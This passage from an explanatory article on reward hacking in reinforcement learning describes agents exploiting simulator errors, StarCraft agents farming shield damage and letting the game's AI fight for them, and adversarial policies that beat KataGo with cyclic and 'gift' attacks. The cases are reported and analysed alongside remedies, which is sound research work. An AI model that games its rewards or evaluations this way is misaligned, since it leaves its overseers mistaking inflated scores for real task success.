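where $a_{\text{free}}$ is the acceleration without any contact, $r$ is the distance between the surfaces (negative when they overlap), $v$ is the rate at which that distance changes, and $k$ and $b$ set the strength of a virtual spring and damper. The number $d$ is always between 0 and 1, so some of the push into the wall always gets through. An agent leaning on a wall therefore sinks in until the spring balances the rest of the push. The harder it leans, the deeper it goes.

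A compressed spring stores energy. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a contact behaves like an ordinary spring of 10,000 N/m and that two bodies overlap by 0.05 m. The stored energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 12.5 \text{ J}.$$

If all 12.5 J of energy goes into one 1 kg body, that body leaves at $\sqrt{2 \times 12.5 / 1} = 5$ m/s, fast enough to rise about 1.3 m.

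An agent that slowly pressed the body in has already done 12.5 J of work and only gets that energy back. The energy is free when no agent did that work, for example because the simulator placed two bodies inside each other at the start of an episode. NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* warns that the engine then applies strong repulsive forces, which can make the motion unrealistic. Training constantly restarts episodes, often with objects in random places, so agents may see many such launches.

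A common remedy is to cap the speed at which overlapping bodies separate. Epic Games' *SetMaxDepenetrationVelocity* describes such a cap for the Unreal game engine, where setting it to zero lets bodies that start inside each other stay there. NVIDIA's guide recommends lowering the cap, but its sample scene sets it to 100 m/s, which is too high to slow a body leaving at 5 m/s.

A fast body can also gain energy by entering a surface within a single time step, before any force has slowed it down. For example, suppose a 1 kg body hits the same spring, without damping, at 5 m/s, and the engine uses a 0.015 s step and updates velocity before position. If the body is 0.05 m deep when the engine first detects contact, it leaves at about 4.4 m/s. If it is 0.075 m deep, it leaves at 6.25 m/s, with 56% more energy than it had on arrival. A policy that can time its contacts could learn to reach a depth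 that adds energy.

Physics engines add damping and other safeguards against this. MuJoCo's newest integrator, added in September 2026, by default replaces any contact spring that is too stiff for the time step with the stiffest one that does not bounce. This adds some extra damping, so impacts can be softer than they should be. A drone rewarded for landing quickly might well benefit from that error too.

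MuJoCo also assumes that every surface has recovered its shape before the next contact. Real foam stays dented for a moment, so a second quick push meets less resistance. In the simulator, an agent that taps very fast meets full resistance every time.

### Ideal motors and missing holes

MuJoCo's ordinary actuator turns a control signal $u$ into a force

$$p = a\,u + b_0 + b_1 l + b_2 \dot{l},$$

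where $l$ is the length or angle of the joint it drives and the other letters are constants. Unless the user adds a delay, the force follows the command within the same time step. A simulated rotor can then go from nothing to full thrust in a few thousandths of a second and back again in the next step, while a real one needs time to spin up. Policies trained this way have no reason to avoid violent switching, and it may be the best way to keep the drone steady. MuJoCo includes a simple delay, $\dot{w} = (u - w)/t$, in which the force depends on $w$ and lags behind the command by about $t$ seconds. The designer has to know to use it.

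Users can also introduce errors. MuJoCo lets them describe damping with a polynomial, and some coefficients make the damper add energy instead of removing it. The software does not check for this.

The shapes that agents collide with can also differ from those on the screen. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces each user-supplied mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape around it without dents or holes, but it still draws the original. A hoop made from one mesh therefore looks open but behaves like a solid disc, and an agent could stand on the hole. Designers can avoid this by building the hoop from several convex pieces.

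### What agents have done with these errors

The classic cases date from 1994, when the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, breeding their bodies and controllers together. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator used a simple Euler method to compute motion, and some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The errors added up to free energy, as one would expect from the $h^2\omega^2$ term, and the creatures swam at unrealistic speeds. Some jumping creatures knocked the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered a collision bug and threw them into the air. Sims warned that evolution would inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, and described this as a lazy but often amusing way to debug a simulator.

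Another of Sims's results looks similar but was a reward exploit, not an engine error. He scored creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping they would walk, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. The engine simulated the falls correctly, but the score rewarded speed however a creature achieved it. Sims dealt with this by letting the creatures settle before scoring began.

Later contests between simulated bodies, such as OpenAI's sumo wrestlers and DeepMind's footballers, are better known for tackles, feints and passing than for exploiting errors in the physics engine. So competition between simulated bodies does not necessarily uncover physics bugs, even in MuJoCo.

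A more recent case is also debatable. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and colleagues (2024) searched for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues count this as exploiting a bug in a hand-written physics engine, but nothing in the description requires a bug. People can also shuffle along on their bottoms, and the usual rule had only kept the search from finding this way of moving.

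Exploits can be more extreme when the simulator is itself a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom, then used only those predictions to train a controller to dodge fireballs. In some episodes, the controller moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. It could also make a fireball disappear as it formed by moving in a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber, as quoted by Dharna and colleagues, say this happened because the controller had access to the predictor's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game's memory, and because it steered towards situations unlike the training data, where the predictions were wrong.

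When Ha and Schmidhuber used little randomness in the model's predictions, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the learned model but only 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than a controller acting at random. When they made the predictions more random, the tricks became unreliable, and a new controller survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

Far fewer cases are documented for 2025 and 2026. Even in the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, the section on exploits of the environment has only two cases involving simulated bodies, hide-and-seek and the humanoid. The simulators, however, have changed. Many now run on graphics processors (GPUs), and their manuals describe gaps that earlier engines did not have. NVIDIA's *GPU Rigid Bodies* explains that PhysX has to reserve memory for contacts in advance when it runs on a GPU. If the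 memory fills up, the engine issues a warning and discards the contacts that don't fit. Continuous collision detection still runs on the CPU, so developers who want faster simulation have a reason to leave it off.

When a simulator discards a contact, a solid object briefly stops being solid. An agent that could pile up enough objects to cause this might therefore be able to get through a wall. The weakness is documented, but so far there is no documented case of an agent exploiting it. It should be fairly easy to catch if somebody reads the warnings from the training run, which may last for days.

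### Errors that exist only between agents

Several of these gaps widen with more than one agent. Two drones flying at each other at 15 m/s close at 30 m/s, so in the tunnelling example they approach by 0.60 m per step instead of 0.30 m. NVIDIA's manual describes a setting that reduces the computation needed for continuous detection. With this setting, bodies generally still can't pass through fixed scenery, but two moving bodies may pass through each other. Testing single drones against walls would not reveal this. Designers can also switch off collisions between chosen groups of bodies, which reduces computing time and lets teammates fly through one another.

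Other errors depend on crowding. The default contact memory in PhysX is generally enough for about 10,000 bodies, but agents that gather in one place produce more contacts than agents that spread out. In *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research*, Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024) point out a related problem in Unity, which increases the time between simulation frames when a scene becomes too demanding. They note that this particularly affects multi-agent training, because it typically has many interacting units. Longer steps mean more tunnelling, so a swarm could in principle bunch up and unintentionally make walls easier to pass through, which no single agent could do.

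For drones, the most important missing interaction is probably downwash, the stream of air that a multirotor pushes down to stay up. Any vehicle underneath flies in that stream. For a 1 kg craft with four rotors of 12 cm radius, textbook momentum theory gives a rough estimate of 9 m/s for the stream's speed. The real stream slows as it mixes with the surrounding air, but near the upper craft it is strong enough to push a small drone out of position.

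MuJoCo does not produce this effect by itself. Its manual suggests modelling propellers as forces attached to a point on the vehicle, so the drone gets lift without moving any air. MuJoCo's *Fluid forces* describes its more detailed air model as "stateless", meaning it keeps no record of the air's earlier motion. Users can set a wind, but according to MuJoCo's documentation this is a single vector that the engine subtracts from a body's velocity. So one drone cannot leave a wake for another unless the user programs it.

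Some drone simulators do include downwash. One is gym-pybullet-drones, which Kaup and colleagues mention as a tool that several groups have used for multi-agent learning. It offers downwash as an option, and its basic physics setting leaves it out. The option applies a downward force to the lower drone of the form

$$F = k_1 \left(\frac{r}{4\,\Delta z}\right)^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{k_2\,\Delta z + k_3}\right)^2\right),$$

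where $r$ is the propeller radius, $\Delta z$ the height difference, $s$ the sideways distance and the $k$s constants. Doubling the height difference cuts the force directly underneath to a quarter. OmniDrones, a simulator for training on graphics processors, also has a highly simplified downwash model.

Even with the downwash option on, gym-pybullet-drones applies the whole force at the lower drone's centre. When a real drone is only half inside the stream, the air pushes harder on one side and tips it. A policy trained with this option could therefore learn to avoid the space directly below a teammate without learning to handle the edge of its wake.

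Flight tests give some idea of how much ignoring downwash affects flight. In *Neural-Swarm* (2020), Shi, Hönig and colleagues flew small quadrotors close above and below one another. They compared an ordinary controller that ignored the other vehicles with one that used a neural network to predict the forces between them. The network reduced the worst height errors by up to a factor of four. Neither controller had learned in a simulator without downwash, so the result shows the size of the disturbance but not how badly a policy trained in such a simulator would perform.

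In a simulator that doesn't model downwash, a drone can fly beneath a teammate as if the air there were undisturbed. If the best view of a target is from directly above it, drones will learn to stack up there, and the reward curve will look normal. They can benefit from this error without discovering an unusual movement, whereas tunnelling requires the right speed at the right moment, and Sims's jumping creatures had to hit themselves in a particular way.

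## How do teams earn reward without doing the task?

A team can also earn reward without any error in the physics if the reward doesn't quite match the task. The best-documented cases come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles built on the video game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, and it became perhaps the most popular test of cooperative learning.

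In each of its 14 scenarios, a team of learning agents fights an army controlled by the game's scripted AI. Each agent commands one unit and sees only what is near it. The battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The designers wanted a high win rate. Untrained teams rarely win the harder battles, so the default reward also gives the whole team points for damage and kills. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual values as 10 for a kill and 200 for a win, plus the damage dealt.

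### Farming shields

Units of the Protoss race have a shield that absorbs damage before their health drops, and it recharges if nobody hits them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his team's policies learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recharge, and shoot at them again, depleting them again.

For example, suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 50 of health, and a kill earns a bonus of 10. Killing it earns the team 50 + 50 + 10 = 110. If the team instead strips the shield, then three times lets 40 points recharge and strips those too, it earns 50 + 3 × 40 = 170, and the enemy is still alive with full health. If this is the last enemy, killing it also earns the bonus for winning, which brings the total to 310, so the team needs seven recharges to earn more. Only the time limit caps the number of recharges, and a defeat carries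 no penalty under the default reward.

The actual code was more generous than this. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on exploration in teams, explains that the default reward takes the absolute value of the change in the enemies' shields and health, plus any kill bonuses, so that it can never be negative. A recharge of 40 therefore pays 40 by itself, and shooting it down pays another 40. In the example, three recharges now bring the total to 290, and four are enough to beat the win. (The code adds up the changes over all enemies first, so a recharge only pays if the team isn't doing more damage elsewhere in the same step.)

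Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers patched the exploit, but it was still there two years later. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) trained three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which have to get close to attack. After a short time the Stalkers won almost every battle, so training stopped at that point would have looked successful. Then their return rose quickly while their win rate fell, and the median win rate over ten runs ended at 0. Two other algorithms reached 100% in the same scenario, so the flaw in the reward made it possible to farm reward, but not every algorithm learned to.

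Later versions of the benchmark changed more. Ellis, Cook and colleagues, in *SMACv2* (2023), fixed what they call a bug that gave the team reward when enemies healed. As described, the fix removes the reward for the recharge but probably not the reward for shooting the recharged shield down. The imitation of SMAC in *JaxMARL* (2023) gives Protoss units extra health instead of shields, so there is no recharging shield to farm. SMAC scales its rewards so that an episode's total should lie between 0 and 20, but *SMAClite* (2023) points out that regeneration can push it above 20. A total above 20 therefore means that the team has earned reward for the same health or shield points twice, although a team can also farm and stay below 20.

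Researchers still train on rewards of this kind. The formula in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack* counts health but not shields. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Incorporating Generalized Human Expertise* (2025) gives the damage term as the negative of the enemy's remaining health. Read literally, that would penalise a team for every step an enemy stays alive, which is nearly the opposite of what the standard code does. A reader relying on either formula would have trouble spotting the exploit.

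Recent cases are harder to find. The first-hand StarCraft accounts appeared in August 2026, but all four multi-agent reinforcement learning cases that Dharna and colleagues count as reward hacking come from work published in 2019 or 2020. This is probably more because such cases are slow to be written up than because rewards have improved.

### Letting somebody else win the battle

Jakob Foerster, who also worked on SMAC, described how the researchers found the benchmark's other exploit. Agents left the area under their control, and the game's built-in AI, which fought fairly well, took over. This happened in the first experiments, which used no shaping reward. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was on track until they watched the battles.

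The reward in this case was for winning, which was the intended goal, so this was an environment exploit, and a sparser or more accurate reward would not have prevented it. Besides changing the boundary, Samvelyan and colleagues took a related precaution, described in their 2019 paper. StarCraft units normally shoot back when attacked, even without orders, and the designers switched this off for the learning team only, so that it could not do part of its fighting by standing still.

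Agents in SMACv2 found another way to win without fighting. Some battles include banelings, units that roll up to their opponents and explode, killing themselves. Ellis and colleagues report that in scenarios with many banelings, agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners, where they could win by default if the enemy blew itself up. The designers limited banelings to 10% of units on average.

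Not every unplanned strategy is a problem. In the "corridor" scenario, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, and the designers expected the Zealots to block a narrow passage. Zawalski and colleagues trained agents that split up instead. One or two Zealots drew most of the enemies away and died, while the others hid in a corner and later attacked from behind. The agents won 91% of battles. This strategy is closer to AlphaGo's Move 37 than to shield farming, though it relies on a scripted enemy that kills the decoys and then stands idle.

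### Paying for progress but not for cycles

The damage reward can be farmed because it pays when an enemy gets weaker and charges nothing when it recovers. Ng, Harada and Russell published a general remedy in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a score for how promising each state is, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. For the shield example, a natural potential is minus the enemy's remaining shield and health. With $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity, the two rewards compare like this:

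| Event | Shield + health afterwards | Damage reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the shield | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Shield recharges by 40 | 90 | 0 | −40 |
| Strip it again | 50 | +40 | +40 |

After three such cycles, the team has earned 170 from the damage reward but still only 50 from the potential-based reward. It can earn the other 50 only by removing the enemy's health.

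With discounting, the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. Over an episode of $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is 0 at the end, the shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, here 100, whatever the agents do. Shaping then changes when reward arrives but adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy with shaping is also the best without it.

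This guarantee has conditions:

- $\gamma$ in the formula must be the discount factor that the learner uses.
- $\Phi$ may depend on the state, but not on the action or on how the agents got there. (Later work allows it to change over time, if each state's potential uses the time at which the agents were in it.)
- $\Phi$ must be 0 whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out.
- The reward underneath must be right. Shaping would not have stopped the StarCraft teams from handing their units to the built-in AI.

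Under the condition about endings, if time runs out with the enemy at 50 points, the last step must add $0 - (-50) = 50$, which looks like a reward for failing. Leaving out this term would only penalise survivors in this example, but in other tasks a leftover potential can make it worthwhile to end an episode in one state instead of another. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which limited training may not find.

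SMAC already had a setting close to this remedy. It keeps the sign of the change in enemy health, so the team loses as much reward when an enemy recharges as it gains by doing that damage again. "UneVEn" compares two learning methods under the default and signed rewards. It finds little difference on most maps, but better results with the signed rewards on some. Samvelyan and colleagues had encouraged everyone to use the default so that results would be comparable.

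Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to several agents in 2011. Each agent can have its own potential $\Phi_i$. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping shifts agent $i$'s return by $-\Phi_i(s_0)$, an amount the agent cannot influence, so its best responses stay the same. The game therefore keeps the same Nash equilibria. But many team tasks have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and shaping can change which one the agents end up in. For example, two robots might be able to either lift a heavy crate together for a reward of 10 or carry light ones separately for 2 each. Both arrangements are stable, and a potential that rewards approaching light crates could lead the robots to the worse one.

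### Shared reward and lazy agents

Even if a team's reward describes the task perfectly, each member still has to work out what it contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. If ten robots share one reward and all behave equally erratically, each robot's behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the reward. Each robot therefore needs roughly ten times as many episodes to measure the effect of changing its behaviour as it would alone.

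Some agents learn to do nothing and still collect the team's reward. Suppose robot A has learned to deliver nine crates per episode when robot B stays out of the way. B still moves more or less at random and blocks the aisle, so the team delivers only six when B tries to help. B therefore gets a reward of 9 for standing still and 6 for trying, and it learns to stand still. Two skilled robots might deliver 18, but B's practice would lower the team's reward until B improved. Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind named this the lazy agent problem in 2017, and it also occurs in simulated air combat.

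B's idleness is a mild reward exploit by the definition used here. Standing still is B's best response given what both robots can do at that point, so B isn't cheating A. If there is only enough work for one robot, B is right to stay idle, so low activity alone does not show that something went wrong.

A whole team can become passive in a similar way. "UneVEn" analyses a hunting game in which two agents earn $r$ if both try to catch the prey at once and lose $p$ if only one tries. Early in training, the partner tries about one time in three. Trying is then worth $r/3 - 2p/3$ on average, while moving away is worth $-p/3$, because the partner may still try alone. So each agent learns to move away whenever $p > r$. In a harder version with eight hunters, three must strike together. A common method that estimates the team's expected reward as a sum of individual values began to fail there at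 a penalty somewhere between 0.4% and 0.8% of the reward for a catch. A designer who adds a tiny penalty for failed attempts, perhaps to save energy, may therefore get a team that never attempts the task.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

A standard answer is the difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000. If $G$ is the team's score, agent $i$ receives

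$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all without } i).$$

Agent $i$'s actions don't affect the second term, so any change in its behaviour that raises $D_i$ raises the team's score by the same amount. The signal also contains much less noise from teammates.

For example, take three robots, a heavy crate worth 6 that needs two lifters, and a light crate worth 1. A and B lift the heavy crate:

| What robot C does | $G$ | $D_A$ | $D_B$ | $D_C$ |
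|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives in circles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Carries the light crate | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Joins A and B at the heavy crate | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a team reward, C would receive 6 for driving in circles. With the difference reward it receives nothing until it helps.

Difference rewards require extra computation because the simulator has to work out what would have happened without each agent. If that means replaying the episode, a team of 50 needs 51 simulations instead of one. Researchers therefore often train a network to estimate the missing term. COMA, one of the algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested, uses such an estimate, and it did badly. In the comparison by Zawalski and colleagues, COMA's median win rate was 0 in seven of the 14 scenarios. IPPO, in which every agent learns from the team reward and treats the others as part of the environment, reached at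 least 69% in all of them. The comparison doesn't settle whether difference rewards work, because the figures come from different papers and Samvelyan and colleagues blame COMA's inefficient use of experience. But IPPO's results show that teams can learn these battles well without any explicit method for dividing credit.

Individual credit has loopholes too. In the last row of the table, all three robots receive 0 even though they completed the task, because any two of them could have done it. A backup agent also earns nothing unless something breaks during training. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. Each of the three robots would then receive 2. Calculating the value exactly requires considering every possible subset of the team, about a million for 20 agents. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent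 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops a learning method from this idea and tests it on SMAC.

Shortcuts in the calculation can create worse problems. Suppose the designer asks at each step only what would happen if robot C vanished at that moment, instead of replaying whole episodes. C can then take a crate from a teammate who is three metres from the truck and get full credit for the delivery, because the team would deliver nothing if C vanished with the crate. Over the whole episode, C contributed nothing, because the teammate would have delivered the crate anyway.

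The simplest individual reward depends only on an agent's own results. MAgent2, a simulator for large groups, uses this kind of reward in a battle between two armies of 81. The Farama Foundation, which publishes MAgent2, warns in the documentation that rewarding agents individually makes coordination difficult. The decoys in the corridor battle, who died so that others could win, would have had no reason to do so without a shared reward.

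### When ending the episode pays

Designers often give agents a small penalty for every time step so that they hurry. This also gives agents an incentive to end the episode early, whether or not they finish the task.

Suppose a drone pays 0.1 per step, has 300 steps left, earns 50 if it completes its task and loses 10 if it crashes. Early in training it succeeds 5% of the time. Carrying on is worth

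$$0.05 \times 50 - 300 \times 0.1 = -27.5,$$

and crashing at once is worth −10. So it learns to crash. Carrying on becomes the better choice only when the drone succeeds more than 40% of the time, and a drone that crashes immediately gets no practice.

A shared reward can make this worse. Suppose four drones sum their penalties and rewards, and any crash ends the episode for all of them. Flying on then carries a total penalty of 120, while a single crash still carries a penalty of 10. The team must succeed more than 55% of the time for flying on to score better than crashing, and only one drone has to discover that crashing avoids the larger penalty.

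MAgent2's default settings contain a small version of the same trade. An agent loses 0.005 per turn and 0.1 when it dies. If the per-turn penalty stops at death, an agent that expects to land no more hits loses less reward by dying now than by surviving for more than 20 further turns. This is an inference from the reward values, and the Farama Foundation does not report such behaviour. Agents that can fight have good reason to stay alive because hits earn reward.

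The step cost has a useful side effect: it prevents teams from gaining reward by repeatedly hitting an opponent and letting it heal between hits. In MAgent2, a hit earns a reward of 0.1 after the charge for attacking and removes 2 health points, which the opponent regains at 0.1 points per turn. Recovery takes 20 turns, and the step cost over those turns is also 0.1, so the net reward is zero.

A designer can remove the incentive to crash by applying the step penalties for all remaining steps when an episode ends early, or by making the crash penalty larger than their maximum total. However, a very large crash penalty may teach drones not to take off. Discounting can also encourage teams to stall instead of ending the episode early. SMAC's sparse reward gives −1 for a defeat. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a defeat at step 30 is worth −0.74 at the start of the battle and one at step 200 only −0.13,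 so a team that cannot win does best to run away for as long as possible.

### Winning by the clock

A high win rate can be misleading even when the wins are real. Ellis and colleagues trained policies for the original SMAC that observed only the current time step and their own unit's ID number. The policies also received a list of currently allowed actions, which includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is within range. In four scenarios, they won as often as policies with normal observations. In several others, they did worse but still won a good share of battles. There were only four scenarios in which none of these policies learned to play well.

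A fixed list of moves could work as well as any policy because every battle in a scenario began with the same units in the same places, against a scripted opponent that behaved almost identically each time. Ellis and colleagues also had a network reproduce a trained team's estimates of how well it would do, with all observations hidden. In all but two scenarios, the network came within 10% of the team's estimates using little more than the time elapsed in the battle.

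The blind policies show that researchers could not tell from the win rate whether a team had learned to coordinate or had memorised a sequence of actions. An algorithm could therefore have climbed the SMAC rankings by being better at memorising, although the benchmark was supposed to measure how well agents cooperate when each sees only part of the battle. More than 600 papers had cited SMAC by then. The blind policies were a deliberate test, so they don't show that ordinary SMAC agents ignored what they saw.

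SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions for each battle, and the blind policy failed in all of its scenarios. When Ellis and colleagues fixed the starting positions again in the five-a-side battles, one standard algorithm won almost every time. Randomisation worked here because memorisation depended on the units and positions staying the same. It did not stop agents in SMACv2 from hiding from banelings, and randomising the arena had not prevented box surfing in hide-and-seek.

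## How do agents exploit opponents, collude and copy each other?

Learned opponents are less predictable than the scripted enemy in the StarCraft battles, but they also repeat behaviors that another agent can learn to exploit.

### Winning by falling down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how much an agent can gain this way in contests between simulated robots. The victims were policies, including sumo wrestlers, that OpenAI had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze these policies and trained a new agent, the adversary, against each one for 20 million steps. The adversary received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It could play against the victim but had no access to the victim's network. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor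 cores.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. OpenAI's blocker won 47% of episodes. An adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over even though the two never touched.

Sumo wrestlers lose when they fall, so in the sumo game the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary had win rates of 62% and 45%, lower than those of ordinary opponents.

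To check whether any strange opponent would have this effect, Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of the time in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so the runner could cope with odd behaviour in general, but not with the particular poses the trained opponent had learned.

The most informative test was to blind the runner. Gleave and colleagues replaced the part of its observation that described the opponent's position with a constant, typical of the start of an episode, and ran the same opponents again:

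| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blind to its opponent | 78% | at most 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a blocker that physically blocks, but almost unbeatable against the adversary. So the adversary's pose, not physical blocking, was stopping the runner. The pose changed the inputs to the runner's network, which then output commands that made the runner fall.

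Gleave and colleagues suspect that policies become more vulnerable as the opponent controls more of what they observe. The opponent's joints account for 24 numbers in the observation when it is a humanoid and 15 when it is a four-legged "ant", and adversaries did much worse in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo. This is weak evidence, because the victim's body changed too, and a four-legged body is harder to topple.

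Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to handle the ordinary blocker. Training against both worked better, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of episodes, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. The new adversaries tripped the runner while lying on the ground, which is at least a crude form of blocking. Each reported adversary was the best of five training runs, so the win rates show what an attacker can achieve in a few tries rather than in a typical run.

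### How exploitable is a policy?

In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy $\pi_v$ is how much its worst possible opponent gains over the result of perfect play by both sides:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi_a} J_a(\pi_a, \pi_v) - J^{*}$$

Here $J_a$ is the opponent's expected return and $J^*$ is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In an even game where a win counts 1 and a loss 0, $J^*$ is 0.5, so if an adversary wins 90% of games against a policy, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.4. It could be higher, because a better adversary may exist. A policy in a Nash equilibrium has exploitability 0. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium, which is one reason to hope that self-play produces robust agents.

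Trained agents often remain vulnerable to a newly trained opponent. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in the fighting game Street Fighter in which such an opponent eventually won more than half its fights against policies from every training method compared. Against IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, it won 96% of its fights when playing one side and 91% when playing the other.

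These win rates don't show whether the adversary found a blind spot in the victim, which would be an opponent exploit, or became the better fighter. One sign of an exploit is that the adversary loses to a third player that the victim beats. The attacks on Go programs have this pattern.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a free program that learned Go by self-play, is far stronger than any human professional in normal games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and the networks in these experiments needed roughly 64 visits per move to be superhuman.

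In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It secured one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the scattered stones stopped it from counting the territory around them. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so the defeat is not very convincing.

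Wang and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much deeper weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

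This "cyclic" adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched version at ten million visits, a search that takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search therefore helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

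KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed up with three defences: KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. All of them stopped the old attacks, more or less, and new attacks got through all of them:

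| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023 network) | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024 network) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

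In the gift attack, a new kind of exploit, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo plays as if it could then capture one back, but that move would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input.

These figures do not show steady progress by the defenders. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. A different attack won twice as often against the newer May 2024 network at the same level of search. However, attacks did come to require more computing. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained from an early checkpoint beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's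 computing, but only 4% of the time at 4,096 visits.

Surprisingly, a superhuman program can't learn something that people can explain to a beginner. One possible explanation was that KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, judges a group's safety by local rules that fail on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to professional level entirely on its own games. It had the same weakness, and even the original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

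That leaves self-play as the most likely cause, although a much deeper transformer might still behave differently. Both sides in self-play share the same blind spot, so neither gains by steering the game towards a ring, and the network trains on few such positions. It then learns each variant that the developers add, but not the general rule. Finding the attacks also takes more computing than defending against them, 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment.

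KataGo has released much stronger networks since, most recently in April 2026. Its update log has no entry about cyclic attacks, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. It is therefore unclear whether the 2026 networks have the weakness, and higher ratings against other KataGo networks are no evidence that it is gone.

A tic-tac-toe program described by Lehman and colleagues made its first move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory. Like the program that beat KataGo, it won without playing well, and it would have looked like a champion to anyone who saw only the results. The fault lay in how its opponents stored the board, so their programmers could fix it for good by limiting the coordinates. Nobody has found a similar code change that fixes KataGo's weakness to rings.

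### A tester that took sides

Agents can also collude, meaning they work together when the designer wanted them to compete with or test one another. A well-documented case involves PAIRED, a method Dennis and colleagues published in 2020 for generating training levels automatically.

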